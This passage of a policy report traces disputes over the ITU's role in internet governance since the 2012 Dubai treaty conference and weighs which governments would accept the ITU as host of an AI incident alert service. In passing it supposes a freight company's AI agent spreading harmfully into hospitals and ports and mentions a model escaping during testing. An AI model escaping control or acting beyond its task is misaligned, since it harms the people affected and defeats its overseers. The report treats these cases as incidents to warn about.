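Many Western officials suspect that Russia and China want to use the ITU to govern the internet. This distrust grew in December 2012 at a treaty conference in Dubai, where a majority added wording that the United States and its main allies would not accept. Although the treaty gave the ITU very little power over the internet, the dispute has affected most later arguments about the organisation's mandate. Governments that remember it will probably ask whether an AI alert service is the first step towards a larger role for the ITU.

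### The treaty before Dubai

Governments adopted the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) in Melbourne in 1988, when state monopolies ran most phone networks. The ITRs' ten short articles covered how operators routed international calls, divided the revenue and gave priority to emergency messages. The operator in the caller's country usually paid the operator at the other end to complete the call, and many poorer countries earned foreign currency this way.

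The 1988 text also allowed private deals, called special arrangements, outside most of these rules. Internet companies later exchanged traffic under such deals. According to the ITU's *Final Report of the Expert Group on ITRs* (2026), some members credit the provision with helping telecommunication services spread.

The internet developed under organizations other than the ITU. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit in California, coordinates domain names and the numerical addresses behind them. Engineers write most of the technical standards in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which anybody can join. Supporters call this the multistakeholder model because companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments all take part. In 2012, however, ICANN still worked under a contract with the US government, so other governments could fairly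 complain that one country had a special role in a network they all used.

### What Russia and others proposed

Russia's proposal of November 2012 went furthest. It would have given Member States "equal rights to manage the Internet", including the allocation of names and addresses, and a sovereign right to regulate the "national Internet segment". A similar text leaked during the conference, with Russia, China, Saudi Arabia, Algeria, Sudan, the United Arab Emirates and Egypt as its sponsors. Egypt denied supporting it, and the others soon withdrew it.

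Other proposals were about money. Phone companies were losing revenue to internet calls, and an association of European operators wanted companies such as Google to pay for the delivery of their traffic. Several African and Arab governments liked the idea, which resembled the old payments for phone calls.

The United States had settled its position on most of these issues before the negotiations ended. On December 5, two days into the conference, the House of Representatives voted 397–0 for a resolution against UN control of the internet. Secretary-General Touré had tried to calm such fears by promising that the conference would decide by consensus rather than by vote.

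### The night session and the vote

To save the treaty, negotiators dealt with the internet in a separate, non-binding resolution. In the early hours of December 13, the chair, Mohamed Nasser Al Ghanim of the Emirati telecommunications regulator, asked delegates to raise their nameplates so that he could get a feel for the room, then announced that the majority supported the resolution. Spain's delegate asked whether this had been a vote, and he said no. This did little to reassure delegations that had come to Dubai on a promise of consensus.

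The decisive moment came that evening, in a debate on the treaty's preamble. The draft already committed governments to respect human rights when applying it. African governments wanted to add a sentence recognising a right of Member States to access international telecommunication services. Countries under American sanctions, such as Cuba and Sudan, had complained of losing access to some services. Western delegates objected that human rights belong to people, not states.

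Iran called for a vote, and delegates added the sentence by 77 votes to 33, with eight abstentions. Terry Kramer, who led the American delegation, then announced that the United States would not sign the treaty. The United Kingdom, Canada and others also refused.

### How much control did the texts give the ITU?

Kramer's objections covered network security, spam, internet governance, the separate resolution and the question of which companies the treaty would bind. These are the most disputed passages:

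| Passage | Wording | Refusers' main worry | Signatories' reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, security | Member States shall "endeavour to ensure the security and robustness" of international networks | Governments could justify censorship or surveillance as security | Countries should protect shared networks |
| Article 7, spam | Member States should try to prevent "unsolicited bulk electronic communications" | Identifying spam may require reading messages | Spam is expensive where internet capacity is scarce |
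| Preamble | "the right of access of Member States to international telecommunication services" | States could use it to challenge sanctions | No country should lose its communications for political reasons |
| Resolution 3, internet | "all governments should have an equal role and responsibility for international Internet governance" | The ITU would gain a foothold in internet policy | Governments had already accepted this principle at a UN summit in 2005 |

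None of these passages put the ITU in charge of domain names, addresses or internet traffic. Articles 6 and 7 call for governments to make an effort, but create no inspector or penalty. Article 1 excludes "the content-related aspects of telecommunications", and the word "internet" does not appear in the treaty's articles. The resolution mainly invites governments to explain their positions on internet issues at ITU meetings, and it also supports the multistakeholder model.

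The refusing governments' worry about spam was reasonable in principle, since a government could classify a dissident newsletter as bulk email. But governments can censor email under their own laws, and several already did. Russia has since tightened its control over its part of the internet without any new power from the ITU.

American accounts of Dubai sometimes exaggerate what was at stake. In a 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, Fiona Alexander and Kevin Farmer write that more than 50 countries voted against changes that would have "asserted ITU control of the Internet". That fairly describes what Russia wanted, but not the final treaty. The countries also declined to sign the treaty rather than voting it down, and the others went ahead with it.

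The governments that refused to sign had a stronger case on procedure. Touré had promised consensus, but the conference settled two of the most sensitive questions by majority. A government that loses such a vote has to consider what the same majority might add at the next conference.

### Who signed, and why

Of the 144 delegations entitled to sign, 89 signed on December 14 and 55 did not. The table gives examples from each part of the world.

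| Region | Signed in Dubai | Did not sign in Dubai |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | Russia, Turkey | All EU members (then including the United Kingdom), Norway, Switzerland |
| Americas | Brazil, Mexico, Argentina | United States, Canada, Chile, Costa Rica |
| Africa | Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana, Senegal | Kenya, Malawi, the Gambia |
| Asia and the Pacific | China, South Korea, Indonesia, Singapore | Japan, India, Australia, the Philippines |
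| Middle East | Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates | Israel |

Some democracies signed the treaty too, including Brazil, South Korea, Ghana and Senegal, which had no obvious wish to censor the internet. The treaty had practical attractions for them, such as clearer prices for using a mobile phone abroad and better access to telecommunications for people with disabilities. Separate resolutions supported landlocked countries' access to international cables and a common emergency number. Poorer countries were also divided, and Kenya and India did not sign.

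The revised ITRs took effect in 2015 for the countries that accepted them. Countries that joined only the 1988 text are still bound by it, and it also governs their relations with countries that joined both. This matters for AI alerts because Article 6 of the revised text is probably the closest the ITU's treaties come to a general duty to cooperate against the freight company's AI agent. China signed the revised text but the United States did not, so Article 6 creates no obligation between the two countries with the most frontier AI.

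### "New IP" and surveillance standards

Technical proposals from Chinese companies at the ITU have since caused similar fears. In September 2019, Huawei presented a plan called "New IP" to the group that advises the ITU's Standardization Sector, with support from Chinese state-owned operators and China's industry ministry. The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for getting each packet of data to the right address. Huawei argued that the existing rules would not be good enough for holograms, remote surgery and other uses that can't tolerate delays, and that a new design could include better security from the start.

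Critics feared that the new design would put more control inside the network. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that it could include a way to cut off traffic to or from a particular address. This could stop an attack, but a government could also use it to silence someone. Huawei insisted that the design was purely technical and open to engineers everywhere.

In response to the New IP proposal, the IETF said it saw no evidence that existing protocols could not evolve to meet the needs the proposal described. It also objected to a second organisation redesigning a system that the IETF maintains. The ITU's members never agreed to develop New IP as a standard, although some of its ideas returned under other names.

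China has been more successful at influencing surveillance standards. In December 2019, the Financial Times reported that leaked documents showed ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video monitoring. Companies from any country can submit such proposals, but Chinese companies had sent far more people to work on them than their Western rivals. Some developing countries adopt ITU standards as national policy because they lack the staff to write their own. Companies whose products already meet those standards have an advantage in selling to them.

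Another source of concern, besides China, was a standard on deep packet inspection that the ITU's members approved just before the 2012 treaty conference. In deep packet inspection, network equipment reads the contents of traffic as well as its address. Operators use it to block malicious software and manage congestion, and governments use it to censor. A standard for tracing an AI agent through a network could be put to the same uses, so civil liberties groups would probably scrutinise it closely.

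### Russia's later proposals

Russia and its partners have repeatedly raised the issue of internet names and addresses at the ITU. At the 2022 Plenipotentiary Conference, American negotiators prevented the more ambitious changes to the main resolution on internet networks, according to the American business group USCIB. USCIB was less pleased that companies still could not attend the Council's working group on internet policy. Western governments generally want such meetings open to companies and civil society, so the group's continued closure adds to their distrust.

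The following year, Brazil, China, Cuba and the Russian Federation's *Proposal on topics for the next Council Working Group Open Consultation* (2023) asked the group to consult the public on domain names and IP addresses. The request was modest, and one of the sponsors, Brazil, is a large democracy.

More proposals failed at the standardization assembly in New Delhi in 2024. One described the move to IPv6, the newer version of the Internet Protocol, as inherently insecure and called for ITU security standards. Another seemed to invite governments into the work of the regional registries, the five non-profits that distribute IP addresses. DNSRF, which researches the domain name system, attributes the proposals' failure to intense negotiations and calls the second's wording deliberately vague.

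Russia's clearest recent statement of its aims is its *Proposal to Improve the Work of the Council Working Group* (2026), which it sent to the Council in April. Russia calls the ITU "the best forum" for discussing states' rights and responsibilities on the internet, and argues that a network that crosses borders needs global regulation. It also suggests principles to stop any state from disrupting another's internet or making rules for the whole network. Many governments could support most of this.

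The section on misuse is more worrying. Russia lists "unchecked encryption" among subjects for the ITU, on the grounds that it makes it harder for states to protect national security. Russia also wants general recommendations for developers on designing protocols and software that prevent misuse. Encryption stops criminals from reading bank details and governments from reading private messages, so Western officials and engineers would probably see this as a request for weaker privacy. The alert body would also need strong encryption to keep a developer's evidence secret.

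The paper also briefly mentions New IP as one of the alternatives engineers have proposed to older protocols. The same sentence mentions QUIC, which the IETF has already standardised and which runs on top of the existing Internet Protocol, so the comparison gives little support to the argument that the internet needs replacing.

Russia is also frustrated with the working group, which it says has made no recommendations to the Council for a long time. Russia asked the Council only to note its paper, whereas fourteen years earlier it had been asking for treaty rights.

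### The contests for Secretary-General

Western governments have also tried to influence the ITU by winning its elections. Houlin Zhao, a Chinese engineer, was Secretary-General from 2015 to 2022. In 2019 he publicly defended Huawei against American security warnings, arguing that nobody had shown him evidence against the company. This convinced some critics that he favoured China.

The 2022 election for ITU secretary-general offered a clear choice between Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American who had led the ITU's development bureau, and Rashid Ismailov, a former Russian deputy communications minister who had also worked for Huawei. That February, Russia and China had declared that they wanted the ITU to play a larger part in internet governance. Bogdan-Martin supported the existing multistakeholder model and emphasised connecting people who were offline.

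She won by 139 votes to 25, out of 172 cast. Russia had invaded Ukraine seven months before, so the result was partly a judgement on the war, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea of an ITU under Russian influence. The 77 governments that won the vote in Dubai had plainly not become a bloc that would always follow Russia.

In Doha in November 2026, Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). She ran unopposed (Telecompaper, *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*). Candidates from Japan and France won the posts in charge of standards and radio. Estonia's Nele Leosk unexpectedly defeated Cosmas Zavazava of Zimbabwe, the head of the development bureau. Russia won no seat, while China kept its influence through seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board.

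The results should reassure Western governments about who would receive a sensitive report on an AI incident. They are less encouraging for African governments, which no longer have a national in any of the top five posts.

### The stalemate over the ITRs

The Dubai conference left the ITU with two versions of the same treaty. Three expert groups met 16 times between 2017 and January 2026 without agreeing on what to do about it, or on whether having two versions is a problem. Some members think general treaty law makes clear which version applies, while others want a single text and think the division damages the ITU's image.

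ITU members also disagreed about whether anybody uses the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). A survey by members in one region found no operators that used them, while another region's survey found operators citing them in contracts. Both findings could be correct, because countries that signed the 2012 version have more reason to refer to it.

ITU documents show that the last expert group on the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs) listed four options in its report: stop discussing the ITRs, pause until there is a consensus, set up another expert group, or hold a new treaty conference. It did not choose among them. RCC's *Final Meeting of ITU Expert Group on International Telecommunication Regulations Concludes* (2026) reports that the Plenipotentiary Conference in Doha would decide.

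The United States was content with this outcome. Its *Proposed Revisions to the Draft Final Report* (2025) argued that the "continued lack of consensus" was the only overall conclusion the group could draw, and a valuable one. A stalemate suits a government that wants no new treaty, because the existing rules stay in place until other governments persuade it to change them.

The RCC, to which Russia belongs, supports a new treaty conference. In a statement attached to the expert group's report, it argues that uninterested countries should not stop the rest from improving the treaty. It suggests that the host of the 2028 standardization assembly could also host the conference. Countries that preferred the 1988 text could keep it.

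Ghana, Nigeria and South Africa also ask for a conference in *Review and Revision of the ITRs in Response to New Trends* (2026), describing it as a way to "call a truce". All three signed the treaty in Dubai but accept that parts of it are no longer useful. After years of argument, they want governments to decide its future.

African governments tried again on November 7, two days before the Doha conference opened, with an amendment to Resolution 146, which governs the review. CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance* points out that the amendment concerned the review process and would not by itself have changed how anyone manages the internet.

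### What happened to the internet proposals in Doha?

Governments brought proposals to Doha on IP-based networks, internet names and addresses, the security of the domain name system and how networks pay each other for traffic. The main organised opponent outside government was the Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the IETF. The Society belongs to two of the ITU's Sectors, so it could attend as an observer and lobby delegations.

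In its *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026), the Internet Society opposes a new treaty conference because it could repeat the split of 2012. It also opposes any centralisation of routing and addressing in the ITU, and compulsory payments for internet traffic, which it expects to raise costs for small operators and harm users in developing countries. The Internet Society has an interest in defending the current system, but that system has worked well enough for billions of people that those who want to replace it should bear the burden of proof.

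Its position on cybersecurity is the most relevant to an AI alert service. It supports ITU training and technical help for countries, but opposes making cybersecurity a main theme of the ITU's strategic plan. On AI, it accepts ITU studies that stay within the organisation's technical field and do not duplicate other bodies' work. A service that forwarded warnings might meet those conditions, but one that investigated AI developers almost certainly would not.

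As with Resolution 214, the outcome is not yet public, and CircleID found no explanation in the ITU's closing announcement. The announcement emphasizes cables, affordable access and AI standards, which suggests that nobody won a dramatic expansion of the ITU's role, but such a summary could easily omit a small change to a resolution.

### An equal voice for poorer countries

Many developing countries see the ITU as a place where rich countries cannot decide without them. Each Member State has one vote, so Zambia's counts as much as the United States'. The IETF is in theory open to everybody, and its standards are free to read and use. But a small country may not have engineers with the time to follow its work, as large technology companies do.

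*Enhancing the Effectiveness of the Council Working Group* (2026), by South Africa, Saudi Arabia, Egypt, Nigeria, Morocco and Tanzania, describes public policy discussions as "the prerogative of Member States". It proposes keeping the working group on the internet intergovernmental while taking more suggestions from outsiders. The countries ask for a flexible programme without binding recommendations and for priority to go to landlocked developing countries, where only 39% of people are online.

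African governments also propose studying the troubles of AFRINIC, the registry that distributes IP addresses in Africa. A long legal battle left AFRINIC without a functioning board, and a court in Mauritius appointed a receiver in 2023. African governments can hardly ignore these problems, because their countries' networks depend on the registry. Their paper would limit the discussion to policy, with no say in AFRINIC's operations. Their concern is legitimate, and treating every such proposal as part of a Russian or Chinese plan would overlook it.

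The RCC makes a similar argument for a new treaty. Its statement says that some countries make technology agreements among themselves that others cannot join, and then refuse to negotiate global rules at the ITU. Russia has its own reasons to present itself as the champion of poorer countries, but the complaint has some basis. A warning service run by the G7 would be open to the same objection.

### Is the ITU still open to capture?

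Alexander has recently made both the pessimistic and the optimistic case. Before Doha, Alexander and Farmer argued in their article for CEPA that authoritarian governments would try to expand the ITU's mandate and start negotiations on a treaty with global AI rules. They warned that "a vote of one does not win at the ITU" and advised the United States to build coalitions and accept compromises.

By November 20, after the elections, Alexander thought that open battles over internet governance "appear to be fading". In Alexander's account, the United States had largely prevailed, and Europe and the Trump administration were cooperating at the ITU despite their other quarrels. Alexander also credits the end of the US government's contract with ICANN in 2016, which removed the best argument against the existing system. ICANN has since joined the ITU's Development Sector. Alexander managed that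 transition for the US government, so the judgement is informed but not detached.

The record since 2012 mostly supports the optimistic reading. Russia and China have not won a treaty on the internet, New IP did not become a standard, and Russia has repeatedly lost elections. Even Russia asked for much less in its April 2026 paper than it proposed in Dubai.

But Alexander wrote a week before the conference ended and relied mainly on the favorable election results, which don't show what happened to the resolutions. Alexander also says democratic nations lead the ITU, although its Deputy Secretary-General comes from Bahrain, a monarchy with few political freedoms. And elected officials can't stop a majority of Member States from adopting a resolution the officials dislike.

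"Capture" is also a misleading word for the Dubai vote, because Russia, China and Iran did not control the ITU and could not have won without dozens of developing countries that had their own reasons for supporting the text. This makes a takeover less likely than pessimists suggest. It also means Western governments could lose again on an issue that many poorer countries care about, whoever the Secretary-General is.

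AI could add to Western governments' distrust of the ITU. Poorer countries want a say in how the world manages AI, and the expert group's report lists it among the subjects that some members would add to the International Telecommunication Regulations (ITRs). The United States has already tried to use the resolution on AI to keep the ITU out of AI governance. A proposal for an alert service would therefore meet opponents who expect even a narrow mandate to grow.

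Excluding content and regulation in the resolution that sets up an alert service would probably not persuade Western governments. The 2012 treaty explicitly excluded content, and 55 delegations still left without signing. A later conference could also remove the exclusion. A trial that ended automatically after two years would be easier to accept, because its opponents would not need a majority to stop it.

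## Which governments would accept the ITU as host today?

Most governments would probably accept an ITU service that only forwarded AI alerts. But the service would depend most on reports from the United States and China, which are planning a channel of their own. No government appears to have publicly proposed or rejected the ITU as an alert body, so their likely answers have to be inferred from their general aims for AI and their conduct at the ITU.

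### The United States

On September 22, 2026, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He also compared warnings about AI with warnings about climate change, according to RTL Today's *'Globalist scheme'* (2026). He repeated the objection on November 19 at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle the technology, but accepted that AI has harmful elements that need careful management.

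The administration also prefers light regulation at home. *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes a promise to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. The voluntary framework for government access to models before release fits that approach.

Some American developers want more international oversight than Trump does. France called a Security Council meeting on AI for the day after Trump's speech, and the speakers were to include Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They were going to ask the UN for the oversight that Trump had just rejected, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*. A developer that favours international oversight might still prefer to report incidents to a national institute it already works with.

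Trump's hostility to global rules has not led the United States to leave the ITU. In January 2026 he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. The Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026) lists them all, and neither the ITU nor the OECD is among them. The list includes the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries improve their cyber defences, and the UN System Chief Executives Board for Coordination. The ITU and UNESCO lead the board's working group on AI. The board's members are the heads of UN agencies, so the group can continue without American support.

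The United States could still withdraw from more organisations under the order, because Trump's review is still open. Leaving the ITU would cost the union nearly 6% of its regular budget. The United States has long been one of its largest contributors, at 30 units of 318,000 Swiss francs, or about 9.5 million francs a year. It is unclear whether the United States has paid in full for 2026 or what it pledged in Doha for the years from 2028.

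Meanwhile, the US administration has worked to keep its influence in the ITU. *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU* (Neenan, 2026) calls Doreen Bogdan-Martin, the American Secretary-General, the US government's preferred candidate, and the United States also won seats on the Council and the Radio Regulations Board. Alexander credits her with a budget surplus, achieved partly by using AI to cut translation costs. That record probably appeals to an administration that has left so many other UN bodies. The administration could support an ITU that manages satellites and standards at low cost and still oppose giving it a role in governing AI.

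### Would a warning count as control?

An alert would recommend actions, and each government would decide whether to take them. A message about the freight company's agent, for example, would recommend cutting links to a supplier. The United States already accepts a similar arrangement for nuclear accidents. It joined the early-notification treaty in 1988 and kept full authority over its own reactors.

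American officials could still object to how other governments might respond to an alert system. An alert body needs criteria for deciding which incidents are serious, and other governments might turn those criteria into rules for AI companies. An alert that named an American model might also lead countries to ban it before anyone knew what had gone wrong. An administration that worries about rules "stifling" AI could see either response as indirect regulation. The US proposal on Resolution 214 would have barred even support for AI governance.

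Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, thought the speeches at the General Assembly pushed people to take sides. He thinks the useful debate is about which mechanisms keep powerful autonomous systems under control (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). A narrow warning service would at least give American diplomats something specific to assess. They would be most likely to accept it if Washington decided what to report about American companies and the ITU made no findings of its own, though those conditions would also let Washington withhold information about an embarrassing incident.

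### China

China has been much friendlier to international AI governance, at least in principle. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it supported discussions within the UN on an international institution for AI. In Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping urged China and the United States to coordinate against AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. But when leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures in September 2026, neither China nor the United States endorsed the idea, according to RTL Today.

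China has also founded an organisation outside the UN. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), it will be an independent intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. The founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos.

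The agreement commits WAICO to the purposes of the UN Charter, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of China's 2023 initiative the next day. Xi presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its broad declared aims are to promote cooperation and ensure that AI is beneficial, safe and fair. They include no system for reporting incidents, and it is unclear when the organisation will start work. But if China later wants an alert service that it can shape from the beginning, WAICO would be an obvious place for it.

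China's public statements about the ITU mostly concern subjects other than AI emergency alerts. After China was re-elected to the ITU Council in November 2026, Xinhua's *中国成功连任国际电信联盟理事国* (2026) described the country's contribution in terms of standards, radio spectrum and training experts. It referred generally to global digital governance but did not mention AI.

Cheng Jianjun, a director of China's state-owned National Data Group, won another term on the Radio Regulations Board in the same elections. He is the Board's vice-chair and is due to chair it in 2027. American officials who already object to the Board's Starlink decisions may be less willing to accept a similar panel for AI.

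### Europe and the United Kingdom

European governments want stronger international rules than the United States or China has endorsed. France used its presidency of the Security Council to put AI on the agenda because it thought the council had neglected the subject. In his General Assembly speech, President Emmanuel Macron focused on protecting children. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said governments could compete, cooperate or slow down, and he preferred cooperation.

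British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a single set of global principles and standards. According to Borenstein, he also said "AI for good" would be the main focus of the UK's G20 presidency in 2027. The ITU's AI programme has the same name, but using the phrase does not commit the UK to working through the ITU. The G20 could be useful to supporters of an alert service because it brings the United States and China together with India, Saudi Arabia and the African Union.

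None of these statements proposes a role for the ITU. European governments have a practical reason to consider it, since they already work closely with the United States there. They also have reasons to look elsewhere, because the EU receives incident reports from companies under its own rules and the UK has an institute that can test frontier models. Both would probably welcome a service that carried warnings to more countries but want specialists to write the warnings.

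### India, Africa and the Arab states

India has avoided choosing a single forum. It hosted a global AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 and took part in the G7's discussions in Évian that June. Agarwal and Nene have argued for ITU support with AI incidents, but in a research article, not a government proposal. India is still probably open to an ITU service, particularly if it also helps India's own response teams.

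African governments' main concern is that AI will leave them behind. Before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance opened, co-chair Rein Tammsaar of Estonia said that developing countries fear they may never catch up, and co-chair Egriselda López of El Salvador said that some still struggle with basic connectivity, according to Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. More than 20 countries have backed a UN-supported network for building AI skills, Johnson reports in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. A government with those priorities may ask why scarce money should go to alerts about systems its citizens can barely use. The best reply is that the freight company's agent could enter a hospital in Zambia even if Zambia had no AI industry.

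The Gulf states and Jordan got the resolution they wanted from the ITU Council after Iran's attacks, so they would probably see the ITU as a natural host for AI alerts. Iran, whose own request failed, might expect an ITU alert service to favour its neighbours.

The table separates what governments have done at the ITU from what they might think of an alert service there.

| Government | Recent conduct at the ITU | Likely view of an ITU alert service (inferred) |
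|---|---|---|
| United States | Backed the Secretary-General and tried to bar work on AI governance | Might tolerate message forwarding; would oppose ITU judgements |
| China | Kept its Council seat and joined a proposal on AI | Would support a UN service but might prefer to report through a body it helped found |
| EU members | Proposed modest changes to the AI resolution through CEPT | Would support forwarding if specialists assess the incidents |
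| United Kingdom | Acted with other European countries through CEPT | Would want its AI institute involved |
| India | Joined China and Viet Nam in a proposal on AI | Open, especially if it includes technical help |
| African states | Made AI a priority and proposed changes to the resolution | Would support it if training comes with it |
| Arab states | Proposed changes to the AI resolution; Gulf states sought help after attacks | Mostly supportive |

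The features that would attract poorer countries could put off the United States. It would probably accept training for officials to recognise an AI incident, because it has supported the ITU's development work before. Giving every country a say in what AI companies must report would be much harder to reconcile with Trump's speech.

### Where else could warnings go?

The OECD runs a public monitor of AI incidents that draws on news reports. It is good for studying how incidents develop over months, but it usually includes them only after journalists have found them, and it would miss a theft of model weights that a company had kept quiet. The OECD's members include the United States, Japan, the UK and most of the EU, but not China, India or any African or Arab country. Anyone can read the monitor.

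Government AI institutes launched their own network in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Members mainly compare ways to test models, and in December 2025 they dropped the word "safety" from the network's name. Their experts would be well qualified to assess a report about a frontier model. However, China was not a founding member, and the network was not designed to alert non-member governments, such as Peru's, at any hour.

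The most important alternative is direct contact between Washington and Beijing. Guterres had called for something like the dialogue between the United States and the Soviet Union at the height of the Cold War. Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and both governments then announced a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the subject "SI". The two governments also set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and scheduled the next exchange for November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports a separate agreement on crisis communications between the two militaries.

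A few more details of the plan emerged in November. The channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own models, and the governments also planned to exchange methods for testing them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted either side to be able to send prompt warnings. But neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the November talks took place or whether the channel is working yet.

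A phone line between governments is of little use if one of them won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) sum up the remedy fairly well in the title of their commentary, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*. Regular test messages about minor incidents would make it easier to send a serious one.

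| Channel | Who is inside | Who is left out | Main limit for urgent alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD monitor | About 40 mostly wealthy countries | China, India, all African and Arab states | Relies on published news |
| Network of AI institutes | Ten founding members, including the US, UK and EU | China and most developing countries | Built for research and testing |
| US–China channel | Two governments | Everyone else | No public rules on staffing or follow-up |
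| WAICO | 29 founding members, including China and Russia | The United States and most other countries | No announced incident service |
| ITU | 194 Member States | Taiwan | No AI alert service or right to reports |

### Why Washington and Beijing matter most

Tammsaar observed that frontier developers are basically concentrated in the United States and China. Those two governments can require their companies to report an incident, or at least ask with some authority. If both refused to share what they learned, an alert body would have little information to send about stolen weights or a model that escaped during testing.

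It could still get some evidence from victims, the European authorities and the UK's institute, and anyone with enough computing power can examine a Chinese model whose weights are public. These sources would probably support a useful trial, but their warnings would often come later than the developer's could.

The US–China channel could make an ITU service either redundant or more valuable. If Washington warned only Beijing about the freight company's agent, a port in Peru would be no better protected. But the two governments would already have agreed on a text they were willing to share with a rival. They could remove the sensitive details and send the rest to the ITU for other countries. Washington could do this without accepting international control over AI, and Beijing could present it as a service to the Global South.
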